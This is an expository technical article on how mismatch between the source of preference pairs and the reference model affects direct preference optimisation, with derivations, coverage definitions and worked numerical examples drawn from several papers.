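# Distribution shift between training data and the reference model in offline preference optimisation

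## Offline preference optimisation and the distributions it involves

Offline preference optimisation is a family of methods for fine-tuning a language model on a fixed set of response pairs. Each pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, with one labelled as better. Training raises the probability of the better responses relative to the worse ones, while a penalty keeps the model close to a frozen reference model, usually the checkpoint from which training starts. The model generates no new responses during training, so these methods are simpler to run and need less compute than reinforcement learning. The most widely used is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023).

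The responses in the preference pairs may come from people, from a stronger or weaker model, or from the reference model itself. DPO measures every response against the reference model's probabilities, and its guarantees weaken as the training responses move away from what that model would produce. This mismatch is a form of distribution shift. In machine learning the term more often refers to a change in the inputs, as when Rafailov and colleagues trained a summariser on Reddit posts and tested it on news articles. Here the prompts may stay the same while the responses differ.

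A language model defines a probability for every possible response. It works through a text token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the probability of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{j}\pi(y_j\mid x,y_{<j}).$$

Such products become very small. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a total probability of about $6\times10^{-61}$, although the model might well have produced it. Software therefore works with logarithms, and comparisons between two models use the ratio of their probabilities for the same text. Below, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, the language model being trained, with adjustable weights $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model.

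### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

A training example consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose"). *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The chosen response suggests an apology, an explanation and a new date. The rejected response advises the student to say that he was busy and let the professor deal with it.

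The label records only which response won. To get from wins to something that training can maximise, most methods assume the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of preferring one response to another depends on the difference between their rewards:

$$p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

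Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a reward lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Zeng and colleagues set out one way to derive the formula, which assumes that an annotator perceives each reward with random noise and picks the response whose reward seems higher. If the noise terms are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, the result is exactly the sigmoid function $\sigma$.

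The formula depends only on the difference between rewards, so adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change any preference probability. The derivation of DPO relies on this invariance.

The model can also be wrong. Zeng and colleagues show that the assumption may fail for a group even where it is reasonable for every member. In their example, three annotators each rank three responses consistently, in the orders 1, 2, 3; 2, 3, 1; and 3, 1, 2. Two thirds of the annotators then prefer response 1 to 2, two thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two thirds prefer 3 to 1. No set of rewards can reproduce this cycle.

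### The KL-penalised objective and its optimum

Before DPO, the usual way to train on preferences was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fit a reward model, a separate network that scores responses, to the labelled pairs. They then let the policy generate responses, score them, and adjust the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

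averaged over prompts. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence in the second term is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over responses that the policy generates. It is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows when the policy favours responses that are improbable under the reference model. The number $\beta$ sets the price of diverging, so a larger $\beta$ holds the policy closer. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for having the penalty at all. It keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate, and it preserves some variety, since a policy that maximised reward alone could collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

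This objective has an exact solution. For a single prompt, dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right].$$

The reward term can move inside the logarithm, where it multiplies the reference probability by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. These products do not add up to one over all responses, but dividing by their sum $Z(x)$ makes them a proper distribution:

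$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}.$$

The quantity to minimise is now $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25 under the reference model. Let their rewards be 0 and 1 respectively, and let $\beta$ be 1. Multiplying each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ gives 0.75 and $0.25\times e\approx0.68$, so $Z$ is about 1.43 and the optimal policy gives the two responses probabilities of about 0.525 and 0.475. The better response nearly doubles in probability but is still less likely than the other, because its reference probability was much lower. Since the reference probability is a factor in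 the formula, a response with zero probability under the reference model also has zero probability under the optimal policy, however high its reward.

The sum $Z(x)$ is easy to compute with two responses, but for a real model it runs over every possible text, so nobody can compute it. RLHF avoids computing $Z(x)$ by using reinforcement learning to approach the optimum.

### From the optimum to the DPO loss

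DPO gets around the same difficulty with algebra. Taking logarithms of the formula for $\pi^*$ and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The second term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry model, which uses only the difference between the rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. In the two-response example, the log-ratios are $-0.357$ and $0.643$. Each is lower than the true reward by $\log Z$, which is 0.357, so their difference is still 1, the same as the difference between the true rewards.

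What remains is a preference probability written entirely in terms of two language models. Rafailov and colleagues replace the unknown optimal policy by the policy in training. Each response then has an implicit reward, $\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, and fitting the policy to the labels by maximum likelihood gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

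The implicit reward replaces the reward model, so a response scores higher the more the policy has raised its probability above the reference level. When training starts, the policy and the reference model are identical, so all implicit rewards are zero and the loss on any pair is $\log 2\approx0.693$. If the policy then doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, the gap between their implicit rewards is 0.139 at $\beta=0.1$, the default in the original experiments, and the loss on that pair falls to 0.626.

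Each training step raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of $\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)$. The weight is large for pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly and shrinks towards zero for pairs that it already separates well. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of the method without this weighting could reduce a model to repeating one word.

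DPO and RLHF start from the same objective but do not always end at the same policy. Zeng and colleagues trace the difference to the last step of DPO's derivation, which drops the requirement that the policy be optimal for some learned reward. The policies that minimise the DPO loss include the RLHF solutions and may include others. The methods also differ in how they apply the KL penalty, which RLHF computes throughout training on responses the policy has just generated. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), the constraint in DPO holds only at the optimal solution and does not restrain the policy during training.

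### Three distributions

The DPO loss on a pair depends on the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses under both the policy and the reference model. A program computes these by running the existing text through both networks and adding up the token log-probabilities. The code that Rafailov and colleagues published takes these four numbers, the positions of the pairs and $\beta$. It has no argument for the origin of the text, so it accepts pairs from any source. The starting loss is 0.693 whether or not the pairs came from the reference model, so it cannot be used to detect a mismatch. The loss uses only ratios of probabilities, so doubling a probability from 0.3 to 0.6 counts as much as doubling one from $10^{-80}$ to $2\times10^{-80}$.

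In Rafailov and colleagues' standard outline of the method, the first step is to sample both responses from the reference model and have people label them. The code accepts pairs from any source, and nothing in the algebra above requires them to come from the reference model. Their source does affect estimation. With unlimited data containing every kind of response, a perfectly flexible policy and labels that obey the Bradley–Terry model, the loss would have the same minimum whatever the source of the pairs. A finite dataset determines the implicit reward well for some responses and badly for others. Sampling from the reference model concentrates the evidence on the responses that the policy gives at the start of training, whereas pairs from another source concentrate it on the responses common in that source.

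Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, write $\mu$ for the distribution that produced the training responses, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model, and $\pi$ for the policy. They note that some earlier analyses set $\mu$ equal to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and others allow it to differ. They assume the two are equal in their own theorems on coverage, which is how much probability $\mu$ gives to the responses that a policy of interest would generate.

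The distributions $\mu$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ stay fixed during offline training while the policy changes, so two different gaps can arise. Initial mismatch is the difference between $\mu$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ before the first update. It depends on the dataset and the chosen reference model, so a developer can examine it before training. Where it is large, the implicit reward depends on very small reference probabilities. Raheja and Pochhi describe the reward as poorly calibrated there and undefined where the reference probability is zero.

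Policy drift is the growing difference during training between what the policy generates and the responses in the data. It occurs even when the two match at the start. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) notes that when the reference model generated all the training data, the policy trains on that model's responses but in use has to continue its own, which may by then look quite different. Measuring this drift directly takes extra work because, as Song and colleagues point out, the KL divergence in the objective is an average over the current policy's responses. Estimating it requires new samples from the policy, and plain DPO never draws any.

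The data distribution also leaves its mark on the solution. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, drop the assumption that the pairs come from the reference model, and the Bradley–Terry assumption with it. They treat chosen and rejected responses as independent draws from two distributions, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, and derive the policy that minimises the loss:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

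DPO thus multiplies the reference probability of a response by a factor that depends on how much more often the response appears among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones. If $\beta$ is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the reference probabilities cancel and the optimum is the distribution of the chosen responses. The independence assumption is a simplification, since labelling one response in a pair as chosen makes the other rejected. But the formula shows that changing the source of the responses can change DPO's optimal policy, even when the prompts and the reference model stay the same.

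### Reference-sampled, external and fresh data

Training responses fall into three kinds according to their source.

| Kind of data | Source of the responses | Initial mismatch | Policy drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference-sampled | The reference model, before training | Little or none | Grows during training |
| External | People, or models other than the reference model | Present from the start, and sometimes large | Comes on top of the mismatch |
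| Fresh | The current policy, during training or between rounds | Little or none in the first round | Starts again from near zero with each new batch |

*OffSeeker* (2026), a project on research agents, shows how developers collect reference-sampled data. The supervised fine-tuned model, which also served as the frozen reference, produced several attempts at each task. The developers paired each of the two highest-scoring attempts with each of the two lowest-scoring, making four pairs per task, and kept only pairs whose scores differed, which left about 21,000. This selection shifts the distribution slightly because it drops middling attempts, but the reference model produced every response in the data.

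External data are often used because public preference datasets are common. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes reliance on them as the main limitation of standard DPO, because the pairs often come from an older checkpoint or a different model family, and the policy's own text resembles them less and less as training continues. It describes online DPO, which uses fresh data, as a remedy. At every step, the current policy generates several responses per prompt, a reward model scores them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses become the chosen and rejected pair for an ordinary DPO update. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) uses a slower version that works in rounds. In each round, a preference model fitted to the offline pairs picks the best and worst of the current policy's responses, and standard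 DPO then trains on them. Strictly speaking, training on fresh data is no longer offline, although the loss is unchanged.

Papers use different terms for these kinds, and "on-policy" causes the most confusion. In reinforcement learning, it describes data sampled from the current policy. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) follows that usage and contrasts such data with responses from other models. Pan and colleagues likewise reserve "on-policy DPO" for methods that sample from the model at intermediate points of training. *P²-DPO* (2026), by contrast, defines a response as on-policy if its probability under the reference model exceeds some small threshold. By that definition, a response generated before training stays on-policy throughout training, and a human-written sentence can also be on-policy.

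Both usages of "on-policy" arise because the policy and the reference model are the same network at the start of training. Samples from the reference model fit the term in either sense until the first update, and in only one sense afterwards. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) takes the strict view and labels responses sampled from the model before training "off-policy", and responses that came with the dataset "offline". The same responses may therefore be on-policy in one paper and off-policy in another, so a reader comparing results has to check when the responses were sampled. The terms "reference-sampled" and "fresh" avoid the ambiguity.

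### What the original experiments did

The 2023 experiments of Rafailov and colleagues started with different degrees of mismatch between the preference data and the reference model. The film review task had almost none. They fine-tuned GPT-2-large on reviews, sampled four continuations from that model for each of 25,000 opening fragments, and used a sentiment classifier to label all six pairs per fragment. For summaries of Reddit posts, they used human preferences from an earlier project, whose responses came from a different model with similar training.

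For the dialogue experiment, the researchers used the Anthropic Helpful and Harmless dataset, which contains 170,000 conversations, each ending in two responses by an unknown large language model. Because the proper reference model was unavailable, they fine-tuned a general pre-trained model, Pythia-2.8B, on the chosen responses alone and used the result as both the reference model and the starting point for DPO. Their stated aim was to reduce the shift between the true source of the data and the reference model. In this setting, DPO was the only computationally efficient method they tried that improved on the dataset's chosen responses, as judged by GPT-4. The experiment does not separate the effect of the extra fine-tuning from that of DPO, so it sets a precedent for this remedy but does little to test it.

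### An example with three responses

Suppose, for example, that a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 0.90, 0.01 and 0.09. Response B comes from a stronger model. The developer has collected only pairs that compare A with B, so C is missing from the data. The annotators tend to prefer B. Zeng and colleagues reproduce a similar table, but in theirs the reference model gives the response missing from the data a probability of zero.

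The training responses are half A and half B, so $\mu$ is 0.50 for A, 0.50 for B and 0 for C, while the reference probabilities are 0.90, 0.01 and 0.09. B is fifty times as frequent in the data as in the reference model's output. If the developer had drawn two responses at a time from the reference model, as the standard account assumes, 1.8 per cent of draws would have paired A with B ($2\times0.90\times0.01$) and 16.2 per cent would have paired A with C. In 81 per cent of draws both responses would have been A, so there would have been nothing to compare.

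At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so the implicit reward of all three responses is zero. The DPO loss then pushes the probability of B up relative to that of A. The three probabilities must sum to one, so any probability B gains has to come from A, C or both. The data contain no comparison involving C.

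## Checking which responses the data can teach

With only three possible responses, it is easy to see that the pairs never include C. A real prompt has more possible responses than anyone could list, and the DPO loss does not show which ones are missing from the data. A developer can still run several checks before training. The simplest is to record where every response came from, including the person or model that wrote it, the model version, the sampling settings, the prompt template and any filtering. A single dataset often mixes sources. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of UltraFeedback, a preference dataset whose responses come from a pool of language models that includes the proprietary GPT-4.

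### Measuring the initial mismatch

The DPO loss requires the log-probability of every training response under the reference model, so computing these values in advance adds little work. Dividing a response's log-probability by its number of tokens gives an average per token, which the developer can compare between sources. The reference model's own responses to the same prompts are a natural baseline.

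Suppose the reference model's own samples have an average log-probability of $-0.8$ nats (natural-log units) per token under that model, while responses from a stronger model average $-1.2$. The typical token in the stronger model's responses is then less probable under the reference model by a factor of $e^{0.4}$, or about 1.5. A low average suggests a mismatch, although a wrong prompt template can also lower the average. A high average is weak evidence of a match, because a source that repeats a few stock phrases may score above the reference model's own samples and still cover very few responses.

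The density ratio, $\mu(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, is a more complete measure, which compares how likely the source and the reference model are to produce the same text. Computing it also requires the source's probabilities. As Barla and colleagues note, developers who train on the output of proprietary models usually can't access these probabilities, and for human writers they don't exist. If the source is an open model, the developer can run the text through both models, and the average log-ratio over the training responses estimates $\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$.

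Even with both sets of probabilities, the ratio for a whole response is unusable as it stands, because per-token differences in log-probability add up. If the source gives each token a log-probability 0.4 nats higher than the reference model does, a 200-token response has a log-ratio of 80 and a ratio of $e^{80}$, about $5.5\times10^{34}$. Two responses of that length whose averages differ by 0.05 nats per token have ratios that differ by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. An average of such ratios over a dataset therefore depends almost entirely on the few largest. Per-token averages avoid this problem, but they describe the typical token and cannot be used as weights to correct the distribution.

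Any average over the training responses also misses responses that the data never contain. In the example with responses A, B and C, the divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is 1.66 nats, and C contributes nothing to it. The reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\mu)$, is infinite because the reference model sometimes produces C and the data never do.

To find such a gap, the developer has to sample from the reference model and look for those samples in the data. C has a reference probability of 0.09, so fifty samples have a 99 per cent chance of including it. Real responses almost never repeat word for word, so the developer has to compare kinds of response, such as refusals, answers in another language or answers above a certain length. Choosing the kinds takes judgement, and the comparison can still miss a gap within a kind.

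### Definitions of coverage

Theorists address the same concern with coverage coefficients, which measure how much more often a policy gives a response than the data distribution does. The definitions differ in which policies the data must cover.

Global coverage is the most demanding. It requires a single number $C_{\text{glo}}$ such that, for every possible policy $\pi$, every prompt and every response,

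$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\le C_{\text{glo}}.$$

One possible policy always gives the response that is least likely under $\mu$, so $C_{\text{glo}}$ is at least one divided by that response's probability under $\mu$. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{901}$ texts of 200 tokens, so at least one of them has a probability below $10^{-901}$. A language model that gives every text a nonzero probability therefore formally satisfies global coverage, but with a constant too large to be useful.

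Coverage within a KL ball applies the same bound only to policies whose KL divergence from the reference model is at most some $\varepsilon_{\text{KL}}$. The constant can be much smaller, but a small divergence does not guarantee a small ratio. Song and colleagues calculate that the ratio for a response can reach roughly $\exp(\varepsilon_{\text{KL}}/\pi(y\mid x))$. If a policy is within 2 nats of the reference model and gives a response a probability of 0.1, that probability could be about $e^{20}$, or nearly half a billion, times the reference model's.

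The weakest condition concerns only one target policy $\pi^*$, for instance the best policy the developer could hope for. Barla and colleagues define its coefficient, for each prompt, as

$$C^*=\sum_y\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)^2}{\mu(y\mid x)},$$

and average it over prompts. This is the average of the ratio $\pi^*/\mu$ over the target policy's own responses. Responses that the target never gives do not count, so the data may omit them. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use the same coefficient with the reference model in the denominator, because they assume that it generated the data. For external data the two versions differ. Dividing by the reference probability then measures how far a policy has moved from the reference model, and no longer how well the data cover it.

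The coefficients for the A/B/C example show how much depends on the source of the data.

| Target policy | External data (half A, half B) | Reference-sampled data |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 2 | 1.1 |
| Always B | 2 | 100 |
| Always C | Infinite | 11.1 |
| The reference model itself | Infinite | 1 |
| Worst case over all policies | Infinite | 100 |

For a policy that always gives B, the external data provide fifty times better coverage than reference-sampled data would. However, they do not cover C at all. The reference model gives C 9 per cent of the time, so the external data do not fully cover the policy from which training starts. With reference-sampled data, limiting the policy's KL divergence from the reference model also improves coverage. Any policy within 0.14 nats of the reference model gives each response at most about ten times its reference probability, whereas the worst policy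 overall gives one response a hundred times its reference probability.

All these definitions assume a fixed data distribution. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) analyses how coverage improves when each updated policy generates the next batch of training responses.

### What each kind of coverage guarantees

Song and colleagues connect these definitions to DPO's performance. They take the reference model as the source of the data and suppose that training has made the implicit reward accurate on average. In their notation $\varepsilon_{\text{dpo}}$ is the mean squared difference between the true reward and the implicit reward, including its normalising term $\beta\log Z$, over responses sampled from the reference model. Let $J(\pi)$ be the KL-penalised objective. Under global coverage, DPO falls short of the best possible policy by at most

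$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\text{DPO}})=O\big(C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{dpo}}}\big).$$

The proof starts from the fact that the DPO policy is optimal for its own implicit reward. It can fall short of the optimal policy only because that reward is wrong, and the shortfall is at most the average difference between the reward error on a response from the optimal policy and the error on a response from the DPO policy. The root mean square of that difference is at least as large as its average. Neither policy gives any response more than $C_{\text{glo}}$ times as often as the reference model does, so the mean square is at most $C_{\text{glo}}^2$ times what it would be if both responses came from the reference model, and the root mean square is at most $C_{\text{glo}}$ times as large.

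For reference-sampled data in the A/B/C example, $C_{\text{glo}}$ is 100. A root-mean-square error of 0.05 in the implicit reward then gives a bound of about 5, up to a constant factor, which is uninformative if rewards lie between 0 and 1. The bound is this large because B makes up only 1 per cent of the samples. An error of 0.5 on B, with no error elsewhere, has a mean square of $0.01\times0.5^2=0.0025$, whose root is 0.05. A policy that switches to B is subject to the full error of 0.5, even though the average is small.

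Song and colleagues also show that DPO needs global coverage. If the reference model assigns zero probability to some response, a policy can meet the accuracy condition and still have an objective of minus infinity. They prove a similar result for identity preference optimisation (IPO), an offline method with a squared loss.

Online reinforcement learning gets by with less. Song and colleagues assume a reward model $\hat r$ whose scores lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, a condition that developers often enforce by clipping. The optimal policy for this reward model is $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(\hat r/\beta)/Z$, so its divergence from the reference model is

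$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{RLHF}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{RLHF}}}\left[\frac{\hat r}{\beta}\right]-\log Z\le\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{RLHF}}}\left[\frac{\hat r}{\beta}\right]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\hat r}{\beta}\right]\le\frac{2R'}{\beta}.$$

The first inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The policy therefore always stays inside a KL ball of known size, and coverage within that ball gives the same kind of guarantee as before, with the smaller constant in place of $C_{\text{glo}}$. The ball may still be large, with a radius of 20 nats when $R'=1$ and $\beta=0.1$. DPO has no such limit, because its implicit reward is a log-ratio that can grow indefinitely on responses absent from the data.

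Neither result holds under the weakest condition, which is that the data cover a single target policy. Huang and colleagues call a guarantee under this condition the gold standard, because a method with such a guarantee performs nearly as well as the best policy the data cover well, even when the data cover other policies poorly. Methods achieve this through pessimism, which means lowering the estimates of rewards that the data leave uncertain. Song and colleagues conjecture that the ordinary KL penalty is too weak for this, and Huang and colleagues replace it with a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence.

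Huang and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the reference model generated the data. Barla and colleagues drop that assumption with PEPO, which trains several small DPO-style models on separate parts of the data and favours responses on which they agree. Their theorem requires coverage only of the target policy and no knowledge of $\mu$. But it holds for a finite table of prompts and responses, and the required number of pairs grows with the square of the number of possible responses, so it can guide design but gives no usable bound for real text. On UltraFeedback, PEPO's best checkpoint beat an 8-billion-parameter Llama starting model in 76 per cent of comparisons, against about 70 per cent for two methods whose guarantees depend on knowing the data distribution. PEPO generates text more slowly than DPO because it runs several models at once.

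### How DPO can favour a missing response

The A/B/C example shows why DPO's loss does not control the probability of C. Suppose the annotators prefer B to A 60 per cent of the time and $\beta$ is 0.1. The loss is lowest when the implicit reward of B exceeds that of A by $\log(0.6/0.4)=0.405$. Dividing by $\beta$ gives a difference in log-ratios of 4.05, so the ratio of B's probability to A's must rise by a factor of $e^{4.05}\approx58$, from $1/90$ to 0.64. Every policy with that ratio has the same loss, whatever probability it gives C.

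| Policy | A | B | C | Average DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start of training | 0.900 | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.693 |
| C removed | 0.609 | 0.391 | 0 | 0.673 |
| C unchanged | 0.555 | 0.355 | 0.090 | 0.673 |
| Mostly C | 0.061 | 0.039 | 0.900 | 0.673 |

In the last row, the policy gives a response that no annotator has judged in nine out of ten samples. A held-out set of A–B pairs would not reveal the problem, because the loss on those pairs depends on the same ratio.

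*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar example to prove that DPO has solutions that RLHF does not. The reference model splits its probability equally between two responses and gives a third none. The dataset has a single pair, in which the first response is preferred to the second. With $a$ and $b$ as the policy's probabilities for the first two responses, the loss is $\log(1+(b/a)^\beta)$, which reaches its minimum of zero when $b$ is zero. A policy that gives the first response 10 per cent and the third 90 per cent therefore minimises the DPO loss. It cannot be the optimum for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, because the third response has a reference probability of zero.

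Song and colleagues object that this example depends on extreme assumptions. A response that always wins implies an infinite difference in reward, and the error in the implicit reward of the third response can be arbitrarily large. Their own counterexample keeps the true rewards finite and requires the implicit rewards of both covered responses to be nearly correct. They set both implicit rewards too low by the same small amount.

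The following numbers are an illustration built on their proof, with the normalising sum $Z$ set to 1. Suppose the reference model gives two responses 0.5 each and a third response zero, and the optimal policy gives the first two 0.8 and 0.2. If both implicit rewards are too low by 0.05, each probability shrinks by a factor of $\exp(-0.05/\beta)$. At $\beta=0.1$ the factor is 0.607, so the two responses get 0.485 and 0.121, which leaves 0.393 for the third. The ratio of the first two is still 4 to 1, as in the optimal policy, so the DPO loss on their pairs is as low as it can be. In general the uncovered response receives

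$$1-\exp(-0.05/\beta),$$

which is about 5 per cent at $\beta=1$, 39 per cent at $\beta=0.1$ and 99 per cent at $\beta=0.01$. A smaller $\beta$ turns the same error in reward into a larger change in probability. Since the reference probability of the third response is zero, any positive share makes the KL divergence infinite, which is how the objective falls to minus infinity.

Huang and colleagues assume that the reference model gives every response some probability, as real language models do, which excludes counterexamples that rely on a zero. Very small probabilities can cause similar trouble, however. In another construction from Song and colleagues, the reference model gives one response a probability of $1/n^4$, and the implicit reward is too high by $n$ for that response and exact for all others. With $n=10$, the response has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the mean squared error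 is only 0.01. If all true rewards are equal and $\beta$ is 1, the resulting policy still produces this response 69 per cent of the time ($e^{10}/10{,}000\approx2.2$, against a total of about 1 for everything else). RLHF would reach the same policy if its reward model made the same mistake, so RLHF's advantage in Song and colleagues' analysis depends on keeping rewards within a narrow range.

### Whether training reaches these policies

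The counterexamples show that harmful policies satisfy DPO's criteria, but not that training leads to them. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) raise this objection to Song and colleagues in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, writing that it is unclear whether DPO can output the implicit reward of such a policy. Many policies have the same loss, and which one training produces depends on the starting point, the form of the model and the training algorithm.

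For the A/B/C example the calculation is short. Assume that the policy has a separate adjustable score (a logit) for each response and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates them and divides by their sum. The gradient of $\log\pi(\text{B})-\log\pi(\text{A})$ then raises the score of B and lowers that of A by equal amounts, and does not touch the score of C. At the minimum of the loss, the score of B has risen by 2.03 and that of A has fallen by 2.03. Dividing by the new sum gives

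$$\pi(\text{A})=0.417,\qquad\pi(\text{B})=0.267,\qquad\pi(\text{C})=0.316.$$

The probability of C has more than tripled, from 9 to 32 per cent, although no pair contains it. A has lost far more probability than B has gained, and the difference has gone to C. In effect, training has given C a reward halfway between those of A and B, although the data contain no evidence about C's quality.

The result is sensitive to the labels. If the annotators had preferred B 90 per cent of the time, B would have ended with nearly all the probability, and C would have fallen to about 0.015 per cent. In this simple model, C gains most when B rises enough to displace A but not enough to take most of the probability.

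In small experiments, DPO has also raised the probability of responses missing from the training data. Xu and colleagues created a task with eight prompts and eight responses, and trained a small neural network with DPO on pairs that covered only some of the responses. The probability of one uncovered response rose from 0.11 to 0.23. In the same task, PPO kept the probability of the uncovered responses low, even though its reward model also overrated some of them, because the KL penalty applied to the responses that the policy generated. Song and colleagues ran a larger simulation with 500 responses, each with its own parameter and a random reward. They used 10,000 pairs taken from the first 250 responses, and the average probability of the other 250 increased during DPO training.

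Gopalan and colleagues' objection therefore holds for the most extreme case, because in the softmax model above, no finite number of updates could raise a response's probability from exactly zero. The milder failure, in which responses without any evidence gain a sizeable share of the probability, occurs in training, at least in models of this size. Gopalan and colleagues add that DPO can fail even with perfect coverage if the model cannot represent the true rewards.

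### Absent responses and shared parameters

Pan and colleagues reach a conclusion that seems to contradict these results. According to their theorem on coverage, a step of gradient descent on the DPO loss does not change the probability of a high-reward response that never appears in the data, so DPO cannot promote a good answer that the dataset lacks.

The calculation for C shows that the theorem cannot hold exactly in a softmax model. C's score stays the same, but its probability changes because the scores of A and B do. For the theorem to hold exactly, an update to one response must leave the probabilities of all absent responses unchanged. This rules out both shared parameters and the adjustment that keeps the probabilities summing to one. The theorem is more useful as a statement that the data provide no direct evidence about absent responses, since no term in the loss depends on whether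 those responses are good or bad.

Pan and colleagues show that a response in the data becomes more probable if it beats its opponents there more often than the current policy predicts, and less probable if it beats them less often. At the start of training, the policy predicts a 50 per cent win rate for every pair. Response B wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with A, so its probability rises until the predicted win rate also reaches 60 per cent.

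Song and colleagues show that the probability of an absent response can also change for a better reason, because the response shares features with those in the data. In their example each response has two numerical features: $(1,0)$ for the first response, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ for the second and $(0,1)$ for the third. The policy's score for a response is a weighted sum of its features, and the reference model weights both equally, so all three responses start with probability one third. The data contain only the first two. The paper prints the true reward weights as 10 and 1, which would make the missing response the worst of the three. Its conclusion follows only if the weights are 1 and 10, which gives the responses rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10 and makes the missing response the best.

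Comparisons between the first two responses show that the second is better by 4.5. The policy can represent this only by shifting weight from the first feature to the second. The third response has even more of the second feature, so its implicit reward ends up another 4.5 above the second response's, which happens to be correct. At $\beta=1$ the policy ends with 99 per cent on the third response, 1 per cent on the second and almost nothing on the first. Both training responses lose probability, while the best response gains it despite appearing in no training pair.

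A policy that always gives the third response has an infinite coefficient under the definitions above. For linear models such as this one, Song and colleagues use a measure that compares features instead of whole responses, $\phi(y)^\top\Sigma_\mu^{-1}\phi(y)$, where $\phi(y)$ is the list of features and $\Sigma_\mu$ is the average of $\phi(y)\phi(y)^\top$ over the data. With equal numbers of the first two responses, this measure is 2 for each of them and 10 for the third. The data therefore contain some information about the missing response, though less than about the other two.

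A simulation with 100 responses and 16 features gave the same pattern. Song and colleagues drew the preference pairs only from the first 50 responses and made an unseen response the best. Both DPO and online reinforcement learning raised the probability of that response and lowered the probability of the preferred responses in the data.

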